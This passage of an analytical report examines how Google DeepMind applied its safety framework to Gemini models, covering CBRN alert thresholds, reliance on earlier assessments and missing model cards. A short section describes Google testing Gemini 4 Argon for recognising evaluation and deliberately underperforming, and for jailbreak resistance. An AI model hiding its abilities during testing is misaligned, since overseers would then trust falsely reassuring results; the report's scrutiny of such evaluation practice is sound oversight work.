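*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 21), 3.7 Flash (August 13) and 3.8 Flash (September 2). Google judged 3.6 Flash to be no material advance on a model that was below the CBRN alert threshold, but 3.7 Flash, whose card is dated 23 days later, crossed the threshold.

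General benchmarks showed only a moderate sign of this. On LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, the score rose from 76.1 to 82.1 percent between the two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have improved more in weapons-relevant abilities. Gemini 3.6 Flash may also have been near or past the threshold without having been fully tested. Or Google may have changed its scenarios or alert threshold after assessing Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the published definition of the CCL stayed the same. Giving Gemini 3.6 Flash the same red-teaming would show which explanation is right.

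Whatever the cause, the alert should have made the next release harder to justify. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold, Google could rely on its safety buffer and assume that Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash would stay below the CCL. The buffer does not support the same assumption for a successor to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* nevertheless relies on Gemini 3.7 Flash's assessment, because the company found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model. Without the buffer, that conclusion depends on the material capability change check alone. A small gain that would be harmless in a model far below the CCL could push a model just below it over the threshold.

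One remedy would be for Google to treat CBRN as it treats cybersecurity. It ran extra cyber tests on both Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had crossed the cyber alert threshold, even though it found no material change in either. Under the same rule for CBRN, experts would do new red-teaming on every model after Gemini 3.7 Flash, at least until a full assessment shows that the danger has receded.

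The alert is also easy to miss when Google applies an earlier model's result to later models. In the card for the Gemini 3.5 Audio models, Google says that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no TCL or CCL, but does not mention that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The omission matters little for audio translation and transcription tools, which pose little danger of this kind, but it would matter more in the card for a general-purpose model.

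### Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026, describing it as a system for coding, business tasks and cyber defense that would be "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026) reported the next day, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google first gave it to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, the date of its model card.

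Google's safety report on Argon is much longer than its report on Gemini 3 Pro and covers CBRN in more detail. The CCL assessment takes up about five pages and the TCL assessment about one. Google also devotes a CBRN section to whether the model recognized that it was being tested or did badly on purpose, since a model that hid its abilities would make every other test falsely reassuring. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in all domains but inspected transcripts by hand only in its work on AI research and misalignment.

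The Argon report also has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests as a whole and how well they resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological harm. Google published nothing comparable for Deep Think.

Two more models followed within weeks. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in late October, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On November 23, Google DeepMind's index listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon. The missing cards do not show that Google skipped the tests, since the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model.

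Google's obligations before these releases depend on how it classified the models. If Carbon and Neon come mainly from the same original training run as Argon, they count as versions of one model and could have been exempt from a full assessment under the material capability change check. If they are new frontier models, version 3.1 required a full assessment before Neon's public release. Carbon's early access might have qualified for Google's exception for small groups of trusted testers, but a later general release would not.
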